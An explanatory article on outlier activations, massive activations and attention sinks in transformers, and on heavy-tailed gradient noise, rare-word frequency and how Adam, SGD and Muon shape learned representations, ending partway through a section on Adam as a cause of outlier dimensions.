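# Heavy-tailed gradients and activations in neural networks, and what they do to learned representations

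## What outlier activations, attention sinks and heavy tails are

Outlier activations are values inside a trained neural network that are far larger than the values around them. They occur in most large transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, a typical activation midway through the network has a size of about 0.2, while a single one reaches 2,622. Attention sinks and heavy-tailed gradients are related patterns. Most attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another, put much of their attention on the first word of the text, whatever that word is. This word is called an attention sink. During training, some of the gradients used to update the network are much larger than they would be if they followed a bell curve. A distribution with so many extreme values is called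 heavy-tailed.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In LLaMA2-7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model keeps one vector per token from input to output, and every layer takes it as input, computes an update and adds the update back. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each of its entries is called a dimension (papers also use channel, neuron or feature). Here, an activation means the value of one dimension at one token.

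A layer consists of two blocks, attention and feed-forward. Both change the residual stream $h$ in the same way, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)),$$

where $F$ is the block. Since blocks only add, a large value that an early block writes stays in place until a later block writes its opposite. That is the usual course of events in the Llama and Qwen models they examined: one or two early blocks write the extremes, and a few late ones cancel them.

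RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so that for a vector of width $d$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a substitute for LayerNorm, an older step that also subtracts the mean and takes more compute. Both usually come with a learned scale for each dimension. Multiplying the input by ten doesn't change RMSNorm's output, so a block receives the direction of a token's vector but not its length. If 4,095 entries have size 0.2 and one has size 2,622, RMSNorm turns the large entry into 64, the largest value it can produce at this width. It turns every other entry into about 0.005, whereas without the large entry they would have come out at 1.

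The attention block moves information between tokens. It has many heads working side by side, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{ij}$ between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

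The head's output at token $i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head has no direct way to attend to nothing. The sum includes only tokens up to $i$ because a language model may not use later tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, and it is the only token that every token can attend to.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. A matrix expands the vector to several times its width, a nonlinear function acts on the entries, and a second matrix returns the result to the original width. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Papers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

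### How training changes the weights

Training adjusts the weights, meaning the numbers in all these matrices, so as to lower the loss. At each step a program computes the gradient $g$, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, on a random batch of text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its slope, scaled by a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g.$$

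Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the root of the second:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is steadily 0.001 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is steadily 1. Under SGD the second would move a thousand times as far. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

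Muon, which Keller Jordan described in 2024, treats each weight matrix $W$ as a whole. It takes a running average $M$ of the matrix's gradients and factors it as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, the singular values. Then it drops the strengths:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top.$$

In practice Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, so the strengths are only roughly equal. Adam divides separately for each weight, so its step depends on the coordinate axes in which the program stores the weights, unlike the steps of SGD and Muon.

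### Heavy tails and kurtosis

Under a bell curve, a value more than six standard deviations from the mean turns up about twice in a billion draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution such values are routine. The usual yardstick is kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the centred values divided by the squared variance:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

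A bell curve scores 3, however wide it is.

A vector of 4,096 entries, half of them +1 and half −1, has a mean of zero and a kurtosis of 1. If one entry is raised to 100, it adds 100 million to the sum of fourth powers, while all the others together contribute about 4,000. The mean fourth power is then about 24,400 and the variance about 3.44, which gives a kurtosis of about 2,060. Raising the same entry to 1,000 increases the kurtosis only to about 4,060, because kurtosis can never exceed the number of entries. With ten entries of size 100, five positive and five negative, the kurtosis is only about 380. Kurtosis therefore reflects how far a very few entries outweigh the rest, but it doesn't reliably show how many outliers there are, and near its maximum it barely changes with their size.

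Published figures need care for two reasons. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which *KurTail* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, defines as kurtosis minus 3, so that a bell curve scores 0. The other trouble is that the number depends on what goes into it:

- Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, compute kurtosis over the entries of one token's vector and average the result over many tokens.
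- Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, do the same but report the first token separately. In the largest model they trained the ordinary way, with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged 1,657 at the first token and 352 at the others.
- He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take the root-mean-square size of each dimension across many inputs and then compare dimensions, without centring. If every dimension follows the same bell curve, this measure gives 1 and not 3.
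- *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports excess kurtosis of a model's weights, which is a different object from its activations.

He and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the ratio of the largest entry to the median. This ratio can also mislead, because it can keep rising while the largest activation shrinks if the median shrinks faster. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) observed this while following models through training in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*.

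### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension has much larger values than most other dimensions across many tokens. The exact cutoff is a convention. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers et al. (2022) count a dimension as an outlier if it has absolute values of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions.

A massive activation is the value of one dimension at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* for activations above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same hidden state (all the tokens' vectors at one layer). In their LLaMA2-7B example, the four largest values in the hidden state are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and only these four, out of some 40,000, count as massive. They lie in two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and at two tokens,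 the first one and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2, hold nearly the same value until layer 30 and barely change from one text to another.

Sun and colleagues also applied a version of the Dettmers criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, respectively, and none carried massive activations. The two are not separate in every model, however. In GPT2-Medium, Kaul and colleagues saw the same few dimensions stand out at every token, with the most extreme values at the first token. Many papers use "outlier" for both outlier dimensions and massive activations, so it helps to check which one an experiment measured.

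Massive activations also appear in newer models, but their size varies widely. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 openly released models and found massive activations, by nearly the same definition, in 20 of them. The largest activation is 17,664 in Qwen3-8B, where the median at the same token is 3.14, and about 696,000 in Gemma-3-27B-it, where the median is 31. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four exceptions, reaches 7,968 and misses the definition only because its median is 13.9, which puts the ratio below the required 1,000. The thresholds also work poorly for small models, so McClendon and colleagues dropped them and tracked the largest dimension at the token where the extreme values concentrate.

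An attention sink is a token that carries little information but receives a lot of attention, whatever its content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that heavy attention alone does not make a token a sink, since a head may have good reason to attend to an important word. The sink is usually the first token, but it can also be a punctuation mark or, in models that process images, a patch of empty background.

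Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured attention sinks by averaging the weight that a head gives to the first token over all positions in a text. They counted a head as having a sink if the average exceeded 0.3, and by this test 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have one. They also found that the first token's vector in the residual stream is very long, but the keys that the heads compute from it are shorter than those of other tokens. Its attention scores are high because its key points in much the same direction as the later tokens' queries.

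The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted to run models on endless text while storing only the most recent tokens. When they stored only the last 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a long book was 5,158, which means the model had broken down. When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

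### Length and alignment with the axes

In a massive activation, a token's vector is very long and its length is concentrated along a few coordinate axes. These two properties are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Rotating the space distinguishes them because it preserves the vector's length but can change how concentrated it is along the axes.

The earlier vector, with one entry of 100 and 4,095 entries of size 1, has a length of about 119. A random rotation describes the same vector in a new set of perpendicular axes without changing its length. It spreads the entry of 100 over all 4,096 coordinates, at about $100/\sqrt{4096} \approx 1.6$ each. The largest new entry will typically be about 7, and the kurtosis will drop from 2,060 to about 3. A vector of any length can therefore have a kurtosis of 3, and a vector of ordinary length can have a kurtosis in the thousands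 if nearly all of it lies along one axis.

Elhage and colleagues explain why the alignment is the more surprising of the two. Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through a full matrix, so rotating the whole stream and building the opposite rotation into those matrices would give a model that computes exactly the same function in different coordinates. Layer normalization breaks this symmetry only slightly, and RMSNorm with a single learned scale does not break it at all. The architecture therefore gives no reason for giant values to appear in dimension 1415 rather than along a direction that mixes all 4,096 dimensions. If a model stored its features in arbitrary directions, each feature would spread over many coordinates and the kurtosis would be close to 3.

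They tested this on a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream 1,280 wide, and found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer and a kurtosis far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The model therefore has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes behave differently from random directions in the same space. Which axes stand out seems to vary by chance between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two shared any of the three largest dimensions at the sink token. Some axes still stood out in every copy, and Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the existence of such axes to the Adam optimizer.

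### How the outliers came to light

Researchers found outlier dimensions while trying to make models smaller. By 2021, researchers knew well that they could delete much of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in blanked-out words, without much harm. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found an exception in two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, numbers 308 and 381, which had abnormal LayerNorm scales and offsets in layer after layer. Setting those scales and offsets to zero changed only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters, but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen dimensions gave a loss of 2.31.

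In another experiment, they disabled the pair either before or after fine-tuning BERT on a set of standard language tasks. Scores fell by 9 to 44 points when they disabled it after fine-tuning, but by at most 3 points when they disabled it before. A trained model therefore relies heavily on its outlier dimensions, but a little further training lets it manage without them, at least on tasks of this kind.

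Outliers became widely known a year later through work on quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. With eight bits, each number is stored as a whole number from −127 to 127. A simple method divides every number in a vector by the largest absolute value, multiplies by 127, and rounds. If the largest value is 100, the steps are 0.79 apart, so 0.3 becomes zero. If it is 2,622, the steps are more than 20 apart, and nearly everything else in the vector becomes zero.

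Dettmers and colleagues saw this happen as models grew. Plain quantization raised the perplexity of their 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than that of a quantized model half its size. Outlier values caused the loss. At 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 of them, all in six dimensions. Keeping the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and compressing the remaining 99.9% of values to 8 bits returned the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity to 12.45.

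"LLM.int8()" reported that the share of layers affected by outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The same spread is smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, which suggests that outliers grow as a model gets better at prediction and that no particular size triggers them.

Keeping a few dimensions at higher precision fixed the compression problem but did not explain the outliers, and two questions remain open. The first is what causes extreme values in activations and gradients. Candidates include the optimizer, normalization, the softmax in attention, and uneven word frequencies. The second is how extreme values affect the representations a model learns. They may make those representations harder for people to interpret and change, or they may only disrupt methods that don't account for scale.

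## Heavy-tailed gradients: random noise or rare words?

Adam trains language models much faster than SGD, while on image classification the gap is smaller and sometimes favours SGD. There are two main explanations, and both involve heavy tails. The first is noise from sampling: each step uses a small random batch of data, and a few batches give gradients large enough to disrupt SGD's progress. The second is that most words are rare, and SGD barely changes the weights for those words. Training on the whole dataset at every step can separate the two explanations, because it removes the sampling noise but keeps the rare words.

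### Gradient noise and the tail index

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the full training set. A batch gradient is an average over many examples. If the examples have finite variance, the central limit theorem implies that the noise approaches a bell curve as batches grow. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption of finite variance. Sums of independent variables with infinite variance can converge to a different family, the α-stable distributions, whose tails follow a power law:

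$$P(|X| > x) \propto x^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for large } x,\; 0<\alpha<2.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and smaller values mean heavier tails. When $\alpha = 1.5$, values beyond 100 times a large threshold are only 1,000 times rarer than values beyond the threshold. The variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is below 2, and $\alpha = 2$ gives the bell curve.

Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index for small image classifiers and found values between 1.0 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. Larger batches hardly changed the estimates. They used the result to explain why SGD tends to end up in wide valleys of the loss, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data. Under Gaussian noise, the time needed to leave a valley grows exponentially with its depth. Under α-stable noise, a single jump can carry SGD out of the valley, so the time depends on the valley's width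 rather than its depth.

Researchers therefore first saw heavy-tailed noise as an advantage of SGD. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, extended the argument to Adam. Adam averages gradients over time, so its noise has lighter tails, and they concluded that it escapes narrow valleys less easily than SGD.

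Heavy tails can arise even when nothing in the data is heavy-tailed, as Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved for linear regression. Take a model with a single weight $w$, an input $a$ drawn from a standard bell curve, and a target $y$. One step of SGD on one example gives

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta a^2)\,w + \eta a y.$$

The factor $1-\eta a^2$ usually shrinks $w$, but a large input pushes the factor's absolute value above 1, and a few such inputs in a row can make $w$ many times larger. The tail index is the $\alpha$ that solves $\mathbb{E}|1-\eta a^2|^\alpha = 1$. For $\alpha = 2$ the left side equals $1 - 2\eta + 3\eta^2$, which returns to 1 at $\eta = 2/3$, so the weight has infinite variance at that step size and above. Averaging ten examples per step raises the threshold to 5/3. In general, tails grow heavier with larger steps, smaller batches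 and a more sharply curved loss. The theorem describes the weights, but in this model the gradient is proportional to the weight and has the same tail index. Nothing in the argument is specific to language, so it can't by itself explain why Adam's lead is larger on language tasks.

### The noise account of Adam's lead

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, linked heavy tails to the difference between language and images. They froze two untrained networks and recorded the length of the gradient noise vector for each batch of data. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the lengths clustered around their mean. For BERT, a language model, some lengths were far above the mean, and the estimated variance had still not settled after nearly 10 million samples. ResNet-50 also trained better with SGD, and BERT with Adam.

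Heavy-tailed gradient noise can provably hurt SGD. On the simple loss $x^2/2$, if the noise has infinite variance, a single SGD step of any preset size makes the expected squared gradient infinite. Clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a chosen threshold, restores convergence at the best possible rate. Adam limits large gradients similarly, because a very large gradient also increases the denominator of Adam's update.

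Two results weaken this explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, clipping the whole gradient sped up SGD, but Adam still did better. They beat Adam on BERT only by clipping each parameter separately, with thresholds that adjusted during training. This suggests that differences between parameters matter as well as differences between batches. Wang, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also proved, in *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance* (2021), that plain SGD can reach the optimum on a class of bowl-shaped problems even when the noise has infinite variance. The two theorems are compatible, because very rare, very large errors can keep the mean squared error infinite even when the weights are almost always close to the optimum.

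### Is the variance really infinite?

Şimşekli and colleagues pooled the noise from all parameters and estimated a single tail index. Pooling can make noise look heavy-tailed when it isn't. Suppose every parameter has Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of parameters and 100 for the rest. The pooled noise has a kurtosis of about 294, although each parameter's noise has a kurtosis of 3.

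Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the two cases separately on LeNet, a small image network with 62,006 parameters. They held the weights fixed and computed gradients for thousands of batches of 100 images. Across parameters within one batch, the gradients were consistent with a power law in 81.8% of batches and with a bell curve in 0.3%. Across batches for one parameter, they were consistent with a bell curve for 66.8% of parameters and with a power law for none. Only the variation across batches is noise in the relevant sense, and a bell curve doesn't fully describe it, since a third of the parameters fit neither distribution.

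*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) makes a separate objection that fitting an α-stable distribution assumes an infinite tail, which a finite sample can't confirm. Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, point out that drawing batches from a fixed, finite dataset can't give infinite variance. The variance may still grow with the size of the dataset if the source of the data is heavy-tailed.

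These objections do less damage to the BERT result. Zhang and colleagues compared the lengths of whole noise vectors across batches, so they did not mix parameters of different scales. They also noted that a finite variance can be too large to be of practical use. Newer measurements on language models vary by model and by layer:

- *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports tail indices near 2 for the attention matrices of a 287-million-parameter model, but about 1.18 to 1.27 for the second matrix of its feed-forward blocks. These estimates pool the entries of each matrix, so part of the effect may again come from mixing scales.
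- *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) finds noise consistent with an index of about 1.5 in a 70-million-parameter model.
- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that the noise in a small GPT-style model grows in proportion to the gradient itself.

There is good evidence that gradient noise in language models has more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The α-stable model, which has infinite variance, is at best an approximation.

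### Training without the noise

If noise causes Adam's advantage, the advantage should shrink as batches grow and vanish when each batch is the entire dataset. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* on two image tasks and three language tasks. They used five batch sizes, from small to the full dataset, and tuned the step size separately for each.

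On the language tasks, the gap between SGD and Adam grew with batch size. Beyond a certain batch size, SGD made about the same progress per step, while Adam reached the same loss in fewer steps as batches grew. The gap remained even when each step used the full dataset, which eliminates sampling noise.

Kunstner and colleagues then looked for the part of Adam responsible. Without its running averages, Adam reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient:

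$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Sign descent did badly with small batches, sometimes worse than SGD, but with the full dataset and momentum (a running average of past updates) it closed most of the gap to Adam. Normalized gradient descent, which rescales the whole gradient to length 1 but keeps its direction, helped less. Limiting the size of large gradients is therefore not enough, and most of the benefit comes from evening out update sizes across parameters.

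The experiment shows that Adam's lead on these language tasks doesn't depend on noise. But it used small models and compared training loss, and it doesn't settle whether heavy-tailed noise affects training with small batches.

### Rare words

In ordinary text, the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/k$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed it exactly, words rarer than one in 10,000 would together make up more than a third of the text. An optimizer that neglects them therefore does badly on average. By contrast, in a task with two classes split 99 to 1, neglecting the rare class affects only 1% of the data.

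In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the words to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD barely changed the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced the loss in every group.

Language models differ from image classifiers in many ways, so the effect of word-like class imbalance was also tested on image data. The first test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. About 10,000 new classes of five images each were added by stamping barcodes in the corners of existing images, so that half the data belonged to rare classes. On the original digits, gradient descent and Adam both drove the loss to zero. On the modified set, Adam made progress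 on the rare classes, but gradient descent made almost none. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern when the $k$th most common class had a frequency proportional to $1/k$, but not when all classes were equally common.

The effect doesn't require a deep network or meaningful data. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced it in a model with a single matrix followed by softmax, using random inputs and unrelated labels. They used full-batch training for this model and for MNIST, so those experiments had no sampling noise. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, as the rare-word account predicts.

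Class imbalance doesn't always slow gradient descent, which can fit all classes quickly if the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage over gradient descent, and the architecture may contribute too. Still, the rare-word explanation has much stronger support than the noise explanation, because researchers have created and removed Adam's advantage by changing class frequencies but have failed to remove it by eliminating noise.

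### A word seen once in 10,000 tokens

Suppose that one token in 20 is "the" and one in 10,000 is "walrus". The last matrix of a language model has one row of weights for each word. If $h$ is the model's final vector at some position, the gradient on the row of word $k$ is

$$(p_k - y_k)\,h,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to word $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if $k$ really came next and 0 otherwise. An untrained model with 50,000 words gives each a probability of 0.00002. A position followed by "walrus" therefore contributes about $-h$ to the "walrus" row, and any other position contributes almost nothing. If the vectors $h$ are of similar size, the average gradient is roughly 0.0001 for "walrus" and 0.05 for "the", which is 500 times larger.

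A toy model from the same paper shows why larger steps don't solve the problem for SGD. Each word has a single weight $w$ that should reach zero, and its loss is $\frac12 w^2$ multiplied by the word's frequency $\pi$. Each SGD step with step size $\eta$ then multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\pi$. With $\eta = 20$, the weight for "the" reaches zero in one step, while the weight for "walrus" shrinks by 0.2% per step and takes about 350 steps to halve. With $\eta$ above 40, the weight for "the" grows without limit, so this common word limits the step size for every other word.

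Adam's rescaling removes this difference. When every step uses the full dataset, Adam divides 0.0001 by about 0.0001 for "walrus" and 0.05 by about 0.05 for "the", so both weights move by about $\eta$.

This correction is less complete with small batches. In batches of 1,000 tokens, "walrus" appears in about one batch in ten. Its gradient is about 0.001 in that batch and close to zero in the other nine. The average gradient is still 0.0001, but the square root of the average squared gradient is about 0.0003, so Adam moves the "walrus" row about a third as fast as the row for "the", compared with 1/500 as fast under SGD.

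The example also suggests that the two accounts overlap. From batch to batch, the gradient for "walrus" is usually near zero and occasionally large, so rare words alone can produce noise with more extreme values than a bell curve would. Some of the heavy-tailed noise in BERT may therefore result from word frequencies.

The choice of optimizer affects how soon a model learns to represent rare items. After a fixed number of steps, a model trained with SGD may have good vectors for common words while its vectors for rare words are still close to their random starting values. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that rare input words, and rare patterns detected in the middle layers, could be learned slowly for the same reason, but their experiments dealt with the words to be predicted. Gradients can also concentrate at the first token, so word frequency is not the only source of unevenness.

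### Muon and rare facts

Adam rescales single weights, which works well when a rare item has weights of its own, like the "walrus" row. In the middle layers, many items share the same weights. Researchers study this case with linear associative memory, in which one matrix $W$ stores many facts as pairs of vectors. Given the input $v_i$ (for example, a country), it should return $u_i$ (its capital). At the start of training, the downhill direction is roughly

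$$\sum_i \pi_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the frequency of fact $i$.

Suppose two facts have frequencies 0.05 and 0.0001, and all vectors have entries of +1 or −1, so both facts involve every weight. Each entry of the sum is then $\pm0.05 \pm 0.0001$, and its sign depends only on the common fact. Sign descent therefore stores the common fact, but if the two facts' vectors are perpendicular, it makes no progress on the rare one. In that case, the sum's singular values are proportional to the frequencies. Muon evens them out, so it stores both facts at about the same speed.

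Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, proved a more general version of this contrast for a one-layer model. Muon learns common and rare facts evenly whatever their vectors, while Adam's balance depends on how the vectors lie relative to the axes. They also trained a 160-million-parameter language model with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the others:

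| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Attention values and outputs | 3.764 |
| Attention values and outputs, and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All attention and feed-forward | 3.565 |

Nearly all of Muon's gain over Adam came from the value, output and feed-forward matrices, where earlier work had located stored facts. In a separate test on a fact-heavy task with uneven class frequencies, both optimizers did well on common classes, but Muon did better on rare ones. Standard Muon training still uses Adam for the word embeddings and the final matrix, so Adam updates the "walrus" row either way.

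Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, dropped the requirement that the vectors be perpendicular, which had limited a memory of width $d$ to $d$ facts. They let the frequency of the $i$-th fact fall as $i^{-s}$ with $s>1$ and counted how many of the most common facts a single large-batch step stores. Up to logarithmic factors, the counts are

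$$\text{SGD: } d^{\,1/(2s)} \qquad\qquad \text{Muon: } d^{\,1+1/(2s)}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $s = 1.5$, this gives about 10 facts for SGD and 10,000 for Muon, if we also ignore constants. With small batches, the two store equally many, because a fact that isn't in the batch can't be learned from it. Muon's advantage also comes early in training. In a simplified model of longer training, SGD eventually progresses at the same rate, and both approach a limit of about $d^2$ facts. The optimizer therefore affects when the memory stores rare facts more than how many it can eventually hold.

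*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) likewise proves that Muon scales better than gradient descent in this setting. Neither 2026 result compares Muon with Adam. Zipf's law ($s = 1$) also lies just outside Kim and colleagues' range. Whether Muon also prevents activation outliers is a separate question.

### Proofs that Adam and AdaGrad converge

Early convergence proofs for heavy-tailed noise required clipping or other changes to the optimizer. Several papers from 2026 prove convergence without such changes. They assume that the average of $|\text{noise}|^p$ is finite for some $p$ between 1 and 2, which allows infinite variance when $p<2$. This $p$ plays the role of the tail index.

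Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, studied AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Liu proved that after $T$ steps the average gradient is at most of order

$$T^{-(3p-4)/(4p)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which is useful only for $p$ above 4/3. At $p = 2$, halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. At $p = 1.5$, it takes 4,096 times as many, whereas the best possible rate, which clipped SGD can reach if its user knows $p$, needs 32 times. Liu also proved a lower bound suggesting that AdaGrad can't reach that best rate in general. If the tail indices of 1.18 to 1.27 measured in feed-forward matrices are right, they fall outside the range of the theorem.

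The results for Adam have other restrictions. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, also requires $p$ above 4/3 and analyses a version of Adam in which all parameters share one denominator, so it lacks the per-parameter rescaling that helps with rare words. Oowada and Iiduka prove that the usual per-parameter Adam converges, more slowly for heavier tails. But their theorem requires momentum to fade to zero during training, and it doesn't cover infinite variance under the standard smoothness assumption that the change in the gradient is at most proportional to the change in the weights.

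Liu presents the AdaGrad theorem as the first concrete theoretical evidence that adaptive methods have an advantage over SGD under heavy-tailed noise. The theorem shows that AdaGrad can eventually reach a small gradient under such noise without knowing $p$, but not that it gets there faster than SGD, which can also converge under infinite variance on some problems. The proofs also can't explain why Adam keeps its lead when there is no noise, and they don't depend on some words being rarer than others.

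## The view that Adam causes outlier dimensions

Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which may make a few dimensions of the residual stream much larger than the rest. Rotating the residual stream and its weights together leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so something in training must make some axes special. Adam treats the axes differently from other directions, and outlier dimensions largely disappear when researchers train with SGD instead.

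### Why the axes matter to Adam

Rotating a model produces a copy that has different weights but gives the same output for any text. According to *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023), if the model and its copy then train on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical at every step under SGD but gradually become different under Adam.

Two weights are enough to show why. If their gradient is (3, 1), SGD takes a step proportional to (3, 1). Early in training, Adam divides each entry by roughly its own size, so its step is close to (1, 1). (Both optimizers move against the gradient, but the sign makes no difference here.)

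If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has the coordinates (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step is about (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. This step points 45 degrees away from Adam's first step, although the loss is the same. SGD's step is still (3, 1) in the original axes.

This matters because initial weights usually come from a bell curve, which has no preferred direction. If the optimizer has none either, as with SGD, a large component of the trained model's activations could point anywhere. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it would almost never line up with an axis, even though SGD doesn't push activations away from the axes.

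*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested a related symmetry inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in a pair had rotated versions of the same query and key weights, so they initially computed the same function. After one step of Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under SGD the pairs stayed together, and under Muon they drifted no further apart than the noise controls.

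Singh's experiment confirms that the choice of axes affects what Adam learns, but it did not measure outliers. Breaking the symmetry allows some axes to become special, but it doesn't explain why a few of them end up with very large values. In the two-weight example, Adam made the values more even, turning the gradient (3, 1) into (1, 1).

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, arrived at Adam as the cause of outlier dimensions by ruling out other explanations. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

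Since the cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, they also relied on the kurtosis test, in which the model scored far above 3. The test works because the entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a bell curve, and so do the entries of a sum of many such directions. A score above 3 therefore implies that the axes are special, but a score of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features that lie along the axes could also follow a bell curve.

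They first suspected LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-dimension scales both depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that uses a single scale and doesn't depend on the axes. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

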